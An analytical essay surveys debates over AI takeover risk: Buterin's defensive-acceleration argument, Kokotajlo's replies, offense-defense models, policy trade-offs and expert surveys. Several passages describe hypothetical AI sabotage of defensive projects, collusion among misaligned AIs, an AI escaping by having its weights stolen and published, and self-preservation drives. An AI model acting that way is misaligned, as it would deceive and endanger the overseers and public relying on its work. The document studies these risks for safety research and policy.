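Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. This fits badly with the scenario's own timeline, in which cancer and aging are cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

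His main example is the pathogens. Filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, might cut it by another factor of 3. Even a crude boost to the airways' immune defenses might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction.

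Measles is a demanding test because one infected person would infect roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Buterin gives the combined reduction in transmission as "perhaps 10-20x" and concludes that no existing airborne disease could still spread. That is true near the top of his range. With an 18-fold reduction, each case of measles would cause between 0.67 and 1 more, so the outbreak would die out at the low estimate and hold steady at the high one. With a tenfold reduction, each case would cause 1.2 to 1.8 more, and measles would still spread.

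The multiplication also assumes that each measure prevents the same share of infections whatever the others have already prevented. This assumption could easily fail inside households. Suppose an infected person would infect 18 others, 2 at home and 16 elsewhere, and neither filters nor quarantine prevents infections at home. If filters alone cut the 16 to 2.5, 4.5 infections remain, which matches Buterin's factor of 4. If quarantine alone prevents three quarters of the 16, 6 remain, which matches his factor of 3. Used together, they leave 2 infections at home and about 0.6 elsewhere. The immune boost lowers the total to about 1.75, a combined reduction of only about tenfold, so the outbreak still grows. The measures could also reinforce each other, since cleaner air means smaller doses of virus, which a strengthened immune system might handle better.

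Partial adoption weakens the protection more. Suppose the factors are independent, but only a share *p* of potential infections would face all three measures and the rest would face none. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, they would now infect an average of *R* × (1 − *p* + *p*/18).

| Share facing all three measures | Starting from 12 | Starting from 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 1.0 |
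| 95% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Even at the low estimate for measles, the share has to exceed 97%. But defenses that fail to stop an outbreak can still slow it enormously. If each infected person infects 18 others, the fifth round of infection produces about 1.9 million new cases. If each infects 4.4 others, it produces about 1,650, which leaves much more time to make a vaccine.

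An AI that designs its own pathogens could make them more contagious than measles, and they would need fewer rounds of transmission to spread widely if it released them in many cities at once. Buterin therefore relies heavily on early warning. The common PCR test finds only genetic sequences that its makers already know, so he wants equipment that continually reads the genetic material in the air and flags new viruses. He doubts that a pathogen without obvious symptoms could reach most of the world unnoticed if enough of this equipment were in place. He concedes that his argument doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but he thinks neither could produce such a sudden and complete victory.

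He also doesn't think defenses have to win outright. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose from an attack that only half works, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it. This is a much easier goal than stopping every disease. But deterrence only works if the AI prefers its current position to the gamble, and it may not if it expects people to replace it soon.

### Code and persuasion

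The disease defenses would be useless if Consensus-1 already controlled the police and the sensors, could hack them, or could convince people that they didn't need the defenses. Buterin thinks whether it would have that control depends on choices that governments have yet to make, such as whether to buy all their security from one company. He disputes the common assumption that people can't be protected against hacking and persuasion by such an AI.

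He still expects defenders with good tools for finding flaws to beat hackers eventually. He cites a fall in the number of bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, but his source is an AI-generated survey, which is weak evidence. His better argument concerns the scenario's 100 million copies of a superintelligence, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person. If they can't write secure software for the machines that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario describes. But the argument assumes that the copies are trying to help.

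To defend people against persuasion by a superhuman AI, he wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal only to them. This AI would be almost as capable as the one trying to persuade them. Giving one to everyone would take too long, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and key company employees.

The scenario doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion, however. According to the scenario, the story would make sense even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The AI gains trust by giving good advice for months without betraying anyone. A loyal adviser would have to persuade officials to distrust a system that had served them well, and would have little evidence to show them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that such tools would arrive in time. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out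 of the delusions that chatbots were encouraging.

### Who would build the defenses?

The day after Buterin's reply appeared, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with comments on the forum LessWrong, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He admits that real events would probably be messier than the scenario's clean victory. He agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare quickly enough. But he doesn't expect such a rival to exist, because by 2028 the leading companies would have bought, merged with or crushed their competitors.

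Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, but he thinks a six-month lead is probably too large. At the scenario's pace of a year of algorithmic progress per week, a company three months behind the leader is missing about 13 years of ordinary progress. He also expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues similarly that open-weight models can't keep the leader in check if they trail by a year or two and the jump to superintelligence takes that long.

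Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, replied that a six-month lag matters less than it seems, because a takeover also requires factories and equipment that take years to build. He thought Buterin's argument made a world where only one company solves alignment look much safer, and that it was a reason not to merge all the companies into one project. Both points support Buterin's argument, but only if somebody has a trustworthy AI near the frontier.

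If nobody does, people will be asking for defenses from the same AIs they need defending from, as Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment. If some technology could block a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. A commenter called Viliam suggested that an AI might make filters that stop every virus except the one it plans to use.

Davidson thought people could catch this kind of sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have evidence against it and could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that mattered. Experts disagree about priorities all the time, so the omission wouldn't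 prove anything. He compared this to OpenAI, which doesn't adopt the governance reforms that people worried about concentrated power would put first, though few people treat that as proof of bad intent.

Davidson's test would probably catch crude sabotage in fields people already understand well, such as ventilation. It would work much less well in fields where only the AI understands the options, and a superintelligence would create many of these.

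The commenters also disagreed about whether hostile AIs would cooperate with each other. Lukas Finnveden, another AI safety researcher, expected several misaligned superintelligences to work together against people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't side with people instead and expose the rest, since people can offer contracts and courts, while an AI that is breaking the law to seize power makes a poor partner even for other AIs. Finnveden favored offering AIs such deals but doubted that people would credibly promise them a large enough share of future resources. He added that once AIs passed some level of ability, people probably couldn't judge which one was telling the truth about the others.

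The AI Futures Project also raised the possibility of collusion in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that summer. The two had argued that governments can shift the offense-defense balance by investing in defense. The project accepts this for some risks, but says there is no defense if the attacker's and the defender's AIs are both misaligned. In a footnote, it concedes that defense might be possible if only some AIs were misaligned. The project also sees no reason for AI to stop improving near the human level, just as the fastest sprinter's speed is not the fastest that physics allows. It expects self-improving AI in two to ten years, a range that includes many futures with more time to prepare than in the scenario.

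Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story in about five pages, showing who builds the defenses and when. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) later explored a world closer to the one Buterin's argument needs. At the start of 2027, three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development, and one of them builds a trustworthy model, partly because Veld assumes that alignment is slightly easier. Agent-4 escapes by letting Chinese hackers steal it, allies itself with the leading Chinese AI, and publishes its own weights. More than a dozen countries start using it. The two hostile AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, so they bargain instead. People keep the Earth, and the hostile AIs get three quarters of the rest of the universe.

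The story shows how a strong rival could deter an attack without defeating the attacker. It can't show that events would go this way, and Kokotajlo found it a bit too optimistic. To enforce the bargain, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for a few months, much as Buterin's proposed switch would. Veld notes that the enforcement works only because people had invested in the technology beforehand. The story gives less support to Buterin's hopes for open models, since Agent-4 gains much of its power by publishing its weights.

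### Policies they share

Buterin wants to slow superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty that covers the most advanced hardware and doesn't exempt militaries. He also supports alignment research and transparency rules for AI companies. He opposes both racing China and treating open-weight models as bad in themselves, because he thinks defense fails when one party gets far ahead.

Kokotajlo wrote that he might disagree with only one item on this list, Buterin's preference for "armor the sheep" defenses over ones that "hunt down all the wolves". He says armor is better where it works, but societies deal with murder by catching murderers because nobody can give everyone enough body armor. He thinks the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be trustworthy, whatever defenses exist. He wants international control of AI development to achieve this, and thinks it could work even if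 attack is generally easier than defense.

Buterin and Kokotajlo therefore support much the same policies for now, but would judge the results differently. Suppose that by 2030 every city has excellent sensors and filters, but nobody can tell whether the leading AI is trustworthy. Buterin could consider this reasonably safe if several other AIs were nearly as capable, while Kokotajlo would still consider it a failure.

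They agree that defenses would have more time to develop if superhuman AI arrived later. But *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### When both sides invest more

Buterin expects better tools to favor defenders in the end. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into a conflict. Their model shows when defenders should end up with the advantage.

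Suppose a program has *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them at random, and a defender independently finds and repairs *D*. The chance that the defender missed any particular flaw is (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

Neither side can find more than the *N* flaws that exist. If there are 100 and each side independently finds 10, the attacker has on average 9 that still work. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 at 90 and zero at 100. Better tools therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender however good the tools are.

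The model supports Buterin's view that even a much stronger attacker can lose. An attacker that finds all 100 flaws can still use only 100 − *D* of them, and its greater skill gives it no advantage once the defender has found everything. But the period before that may be dangerous, and in practice a single flaw may be enough for an attack to succeed. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. It also ignores the possibility that the defender's own tools work for the attacker. If the defender's AI secretly leaves out 5 of the 100 flaws, those 5 remain open however much the defender spends.

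Garfinkel and Dafoe also describe general conditions that are enough to produce this pattern. The most important for Buterin is that defenders can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this condition holds for missile defense. If each interceptor stops its target 90% of the time, one missile gets through on average when 10 are fired at 10 interceptors, and ten get through when 100 are fired at 100, so equal growth on both sides helps the attacker.

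They left pathogens for later work. Vaccines for particular diseases would resemble the interceptors, because an attacker can keep inventing new pathogens. Clean air comes closer to covering every route, since a filter can catch a virus that nobody has identified. This is a good reason for Buterin to prefer it, although filters don't stop pathogens spread by food, water or insects.

The wider research on war gives defensive acceleration less support. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventions, and that defensive technologies such as anti-missile systems can be very destabilizing. A country that expects its rival to become invulnerable has a reason to attack first. The post makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology, where it calls some defensive work very promising.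 The drones and interceptors needed against a robot army might still frighten a neighboring country, though air filters are unlikely to.

### What each side would have to show

Buterin would have to show that the defenses, used together, work about as well as he claims. Researchers could begin to test this by equipping whole towns and measuring how ordinary respiratory infections spread. He would also have to show that people can trust what AI builds for them. To test that, researchers could have a strong model hide flaws in software or in a sensor's design, then see whether people with a weaker model find them. The sabotage objection is much weaker against simple defenses installed before superintelligence exists, because a fan or a filter contains little that an AI could corrupt. But Buterin admits that many of his measures may be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, so he needs either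 more years than the scenario allows or a trustworthy AI to do the work.

Kokotajlo would have to show that the leading AI would get too far ahead for a rival to matter, and that the other top AIs would be untrustworthy too. Outsiders can partly track the leader's advantage if companies disclose what they use internally. Collusion is harder to study, but researchers can offer models from different companies rewards for reporting one another's sabotage and see whether they accept. If the models still cover for each other, that would be strong evidence against Buterin's hope of using the second-strongest AI against the strongest. If they report each other, that would be encouraging for models of similar ability, but a superintelligence could offer other AIs more in return for colluding.

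## Late 2025: How risk estimates produce conflicting policies

Buterin and Kokotajlo want many of the same policies for now, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such agreement can't extend to every policy. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power. Spreading AI through open models would distribute power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension "inescapable" in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

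They therefore doubt that compromise on these policies would work, and a half measure can easily have the disadvantages of both approaches. A country that licensed three developers while foreign companies kept publishing their weights would concentrate its own market without doing much to contain the spread of AI models.

### What both sides endorsed

At a two-day workshop in July 2025 hosted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a joint statement. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* on the blog of the magazine Asterisk. The other signatories were Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people who wrote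 "AI 2027".

Much of the agreement depends on what they call "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and cheaper. They all think AI will be a normal technology until about the time strong AGI arrives, and at least as important as the internet. They also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI would need a long period of learning from the real world. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

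The five agreed on quite a lot of policy:

- Developers of frontier models should have to disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors test their systems during and after training, and explain why they believe the systems are safe.
- Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers need stronger legal protection.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow the industry and evaluate models themselves.
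- Researchers should get more support for alignment, which remains unsolved, but nobody should rely on it as the only defense.
- AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because it helps defenders.
- Governments should watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which a company's AI rapidly improves itself while outsiders know nothing about it.

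They have different reasons for some of this. For Narayanan and Kapoor, keeping AI away from critical systems is part of lasting human control. The other three fear AI more and doubt that control can last, but they are also more willing to eventually let AI make important decisions. They add in a footnote that this may make sense once somebody has rigorously shown that it is safe.

The statement does not mention licensing, open-weight models or limits on computing power. The agreement therefore covers policies that help whether or not strong AGI is near, and leaves out most of those that Narayanan and Kapoor thought would be hard to compromise on.

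### A break-even sum

Opposite effects don't rule out a sensible choice, because one effect may be much larger than the other. A made-up example shows how much depends on the chance of takeover. Suppose a restriction on frontier AI would halve the chance of takeover, *T*, but add 3 percentage points to the chance that a few people gain permanent power, and suppose that both outcomes would be equally bad. The restriction then pays only if

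*T*/2 > 3%, so *T* > 6%

At a 1% chance of takeover, the restriction removes half a point of risk but adds three by concentrating power, so it makes things worse. At 10%, it removes five points, for a net reduction of two. At 50%, the net reduction is 22 points, and the added risk from concentrated power hardly matters. People who disagree only about *T* can therefore reach opposite conclusions without being careless or indifferent to each other's concerns.

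The threshold also depends on misuse and lost benefits. If keeping models away from criminals lowers the risk of equally bad misuse by one percentage point, the threshold falls to 4%. If delayed medicines and slower growth are also as bad as two points of takeover risk, it rises to 8%. But Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions can leave defenders without good tools. If the restriction therefore raises the misuse risk by a point instead of lowering it, and the lost benefits stay the same, the threshold is 12%.

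| What the sum includes | Break-even chance of takeover | Net gain at 1% | Net gain at 10% | Net gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover and concentration of power | 6% | −2.5 | +2 | +22 |
| Also, one point less misuse | 4% | −1.5 | +3 | +23 |
| Also, benefits worth two points lost | 8% | −3.5 | +1 | +21 |
| Same lost benefits, but one point more misuse | 12% | −5.5 | −1 | +19 |

In every row, someone who puts the risk at 1% rejects the restriction and someone who puts it at 50% accepts the restriction. At 10%, which is near Buterin's estimate, the answer depends on a difference of a couple of percentage points in the estimate for misuse, and nobody has good figures for that.

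Two points is a large allowance for lost benefits. By the comparison of expected deaths that counted against Andreessen, it equals every death in the world for about two years and eight months, so a short delay is unlikely to cost that much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) poses the problem the other way around, by asking how large a risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. ("P(doom)" is a loose name for the chance of an AI catastrophe.)

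The result depends just as much on how well the restriction works. If it binds only some developers and cuts the chance of takeover by a tenth instead of half, the threshold under the third row's assumptions is 40%. The threshold would fall if permanent rule by a few people were less bad than takeover, as many people would say it is if most of humanity survives. In the simplest version of the calculation, treating it as half as bad lowers the threshold from 6% to 3%.

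The three points of added concentration are probably the hardest number to defend, because they should include only the concentration that the restriction itself would cause. Almost 70% of the 350 experts in a Council on Foreign Relations survey expected the leading AI laboratories to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. If they are right, much of the concentration may happen without any restriction. A badly designed license could still increase it, while a rule that slowed the leaders more than their rivals could reduce it.

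### If a large lead is itself dangerous

The sum treats takeover and concentration of power as separate dangers, but they are connected if Buterin is right to worry about any one party getting far ahead. A restriction that leaves one company in front could then also raise the chance of takeover, because no other company would have an AI strong enough to resist the leader's.

Suppose licensing halves the chance of takeover by making the leading developer more careful, but also makes takeover two and a half times as likely by removing strong rivals. Together, these effects multiply the risk by 0.5 × 2.5, or 1.25, so a 10% risk becomes 12.5% and a 50% risk becomes 62.5%. There is no longer a threshold of risk above which licensing is worthwhile, because licensing adds more risk when the initial estimate is higher.

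This applies to policies that favor a few developers and much less to ones that slow everyone equally. It helps explain why Buterin can object to licensing a few companies while considering a switch that would cut computing power for every developer. Kokotajlo would dispute the multiplier because he expects the strong rivals to disappear even without licensing, in which case licensing would not be the cause. He and Buterin could assign the same probability to takeover and still disagree about whether licensing raises it.

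### Choosing without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on risk estimates. They had already argued that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. In the 2025 essay, they add that the effects of each policy are just as uncertain, and that sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. They also don't know how to quantify the harm of violating the principle that a state must justify its restrictions to reasonable people who disagree.

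They advise governments to prefer policies that remain "helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. This rule works well for most of the policies in the joint statement. For example, if a hospital has to report a cyberattack, officials learn something useful whether AI is a normal technology or a step toward superintelligence.

The rule is less useful where policies conflict, because whether a policy is harmful depends on what it is compared with. If it is compared with current policy, the rule favors whatever is already in place. Suppose a restriction would reduce welfare by 3 units if AI is normal and increase it by 10 if takeover is a real threat. Under the rule, a government without the restriction should not adopt it, since it might do harm. But a government that already has the restriction should not repeal it either, since repeal would lower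 welfare by 10 units if the threat is real.

A government can avoid relying on a default by choosing the policy whose worst possible mistake is smallest. In this example, the worst mistake loses 10 units without the restriction and 3 units with it, so the government would choose the restriction. If the restriction instead lost 10 units in the normal world and saved 3 in the dangerous one, the government would reject it. It doesn't need probabilities for this comparison, but it does need estimates of how much each policy would help or hurt, which Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust.

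They could reply that freedom should be the default, since they hold that restrictions need justifying. That gives their rule a fixed starting point but doesn't protect all of their own recommendations. A public subsidy for open models restricts nobody, but it could do harm if superintelligence is a real threat, so on a strict reading of their rule the government shouldn't pay it.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security*. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Comparing estimated risk with tolerable risk is more informative than a probability alone, because two people who both say 5% may tolerate very different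 risks. The sample is small, however, and the survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### How far apart the experts are

Individual estimates range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, Buterin at 10%, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95%. Some of these figures are for extinction and others include any permanent loss of human control, but this difference can't plausibly explain a gap of more than 9,000 to one.

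The best-known surveys of ordinary researchers come from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. One version of its question asked for the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If those answers were chances of takeover, the median would be just below the 6% threshold from the simplest calculation, and the mean would be well above it. A minority with very high estimates, who may be badly wrong, raise the mean, but the median would be the same even if all of them had said 99%.

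AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a new survey, conducted in 2024, of people who had published at leading AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, according to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027", stresses that most respondents were academics with no AI company to promote. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, had already given at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad, so comparing the new result with the 5% median would exaggerate the change.

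A larger survey from the same year gives a very different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. In the summer of 2024, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. Deliberate malicious use came first with about 11%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control, and about the same share named concentrated power. Most respondents (87%) thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks.

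O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. They criticize AI Impacts for asking people to predict things nobody can know, and argue that asking for a probability hides how uncertain respondents are. That criticism has some merit, but their own question measures priorities, so it can't show that researchers consider extinction unlikely. Someone who gives a 10% chance to extinction and a 90% chance to widespread fraud may well name fraud as the bigger worry, so both surveys could be accurate about the same people.

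Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers in one survey gave median dates more than 69 years apart for two similar milestones: machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and the full automation of labor. If people can be that inconsistent about dates, their probabilities of extinction probably aren't very precise either.

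Survey estimates also depend on who answers. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 usable responses are 4.3% of those invited. Nobody knows whether the rest were more worried, less worried or about as worried. Self-selection can have a strong effect. Before a Harvard event on existential risk, the audience gave an average estimate of about 50%, though they answered a slightly different question more than two years after the AI Impacts survey.

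*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They should know the arguments better than other AI researchers do, but the group probably underrepresents people who consider the risks negligible, since such people are unlikely to spend two years working on them.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. These researchers may not agree about takeover, because people can also want a slowdown to protect jobs or to give hospitals time to repair their software.

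### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, including a few AI safety researchers. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off if it misbehaved, and that others exaggerated the danger. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation.

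Academics and safety researchers differed especially widely on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics rated the claim 2.9 on average, while safety researchers rated it 1.3. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably side with neither group, since they think people have to work to keep AI a tool.

The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Field suggests that safety researchers should explain such concepts better.

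Ignorance may explain some of the disagreement, but the study can't show how much. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry could just as easily have come before the knowledge. Knowing a theory also doesn't make it true. The sample is weak too, since about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of respondents, and most of them came through a single fellowship program.

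Later interviews suggest that where researchers work is another source of disagreement. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would cause explosive progress. Company researchers may know more about what unreleased models can do, or they may have absorbed their employers' expectations.

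The 25 most often raised concerns about concentrated power and about progress accelerating out of public view. Both sides of the joint statement had warned about the second. It is also easier to act on than a disputed probability of extinction, because someone who puts that probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both want to know what a company's most advanced AI is doing.

### Where each camp ends up

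Nearly all the camps favor transparency and spending on defense, although MIRI considers these far from sufficient. They divide over licensing, open release and limits on computing power, measures whose value depends on how likely takeover is and who would hold power afterwards. Liability falls between these two groups. Narayanan and Kapoor think it suits AI better than trying to foresee every risk, but they worry that courts will struggle to establish what caused a harm and that fear of lawsuits will discourage useful development.

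The table leaves out people who want a careful company to stay ahead, because they are harder to classify. The verdicts marked "implied" follow from a camp's standard, but its best-known members have not clearly stated them.

| | Halt (MIRI) | Alignment optimists (Belrose and Pope) | Open development (LeCun, Zuckerberg) | Defensive acceleration (Buterin) | Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
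|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Key estimates** | Even a 10% risk is decisive; Yudkowsky says over 95% | About a 1% chance of takeover | LeCun says under 0.01%; others vary | About a 10% chance of a terrible outcome; perhaps only five years to prepare | No probability; large effects take decades |
| **Standard** | Society can stop frontier AI until somebody shows it is safe | Researchers can keep testing and correcting new models while progress stays gradual | Many parties can use, inspect and change capable AI | Defenses arrive before the means of attack spread, without central control | Institutions notice harm, recover quickly and put AI to good use |
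| **Licensing** | For, below a hard cap on computation | Against if it holds up research (implied) | Against if it shuts out smaller developers | Against licensing only a few companies | Against |
| **Open release** | Only for models below the cap (implied) | Depends on misuse, which easy alignment doesn't solve (implied) | For | For in most cases | For, with caution |
| **Computing limits** | For, worldwide | Against a pause or a treaty | Against (implied) | For in an emergency, and equally for everyone | Against, as unenforceable |
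| **Liability** | Not enough alone (implied) | Acceptable if research continues (implied) | Against liability for what others do with a model | For, starting with users | Useful but limited |
| **Transparency rules** | For, but not enough (implied) | For if they help researchers find errors (implied) | For | For | For |
| **Defense spending** | Useful but not enough | Useful against misuse (implied) | For, with open tools (implied) | The first priority | For |

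## 2025–2026: Is AI changing society as gradually as predicted?

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI's large effects will take decades. Their standard relies heavily on this forecast because it assumes that institutions have time to notice harms and adapt. Testing the forecast requires looking separately at what models can do, how much people use them, and how output and jobs change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to advance quickly, with use and economic effects lagging behind.

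AI capabilities have advanced quickly. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI already appears to be speeding up research. One of their examples is the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. AI has also become good at office work. Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, writes in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did.

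A model that can do a task may not do it every time. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan described tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. Most tests of AI agents give the same 70% score to an agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and to one that fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task. A company can safely hand the first agent the tasks it always completes, but the second is nearly useless for unsupervised work.

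### Many users, shallow use

Surveys give very different figures for AI adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau's business survey. In a survey of individuals that November, about 41% said they used generative AI for work. That winter, three central banks and an Australian university asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions, and 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

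Part of the gap probably comes from counting firms instead of workers. Suppose an economy has ten firms with 500 workers each and 90 firms with five each. If all the large firms and eight of the small ones use AI, only 18% of firms use it, but 92% of workers are at a firm that does. Survey wording also matters, and the Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025. Before the change, the adoption rate it reported had grown 68% in a year. Two more years at that pace would take it from 18% to about half of all firms, much faster than factories adopted electricity.

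None of these figures measures how much anyone uses AI. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of US executives, similarly describes adoption as widespread but shallow. Narayanan and Kapoor expected roughly this, since a company can buy AI in a day but may need years to reorganize around it. Narayanan said in July that this reorganization had not really started even in software engineering, one of the first fields to take up AI agents.

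The evidence is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, caution is not slowing adoption enough in some of the places that most need it.

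### What has changed in output

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman estimates that building data centers had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to compare the economy with and without the boom. Spending on data centers and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that 75% of this went to imports, which don't add to GDP. When he includes the stock market gains that came with the boom, he estimates that GDP is about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower than they would have been without it.

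These small numbers aren't evidence that AI is a normal technology, because the simulation leaves out any productivity gain from using AI. Furman's 0.3% measures a construction boom and would be the same if every new data center stood idle. The boom might come before a rapid transformation, a slow one or a crash.

Productivity is a better test, and economists disagree about it. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise it, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he guessed that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, according to Feng's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"). Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that AI had raised productivity in some areas but had not produced a "miracle" in the economy as a whole. He calculates that the growth of 2024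 and 2025 did not come from using the same workers and equipment more efficiently, and that this efficiency fell in 2026.

In February the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that a productivity liftoff had begun (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The economist Alex Imas changed his mind in March after a large upward revision to the official data, and wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that he now saw signs of AI in the aggregate figures. But Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June, think the recent productivity pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

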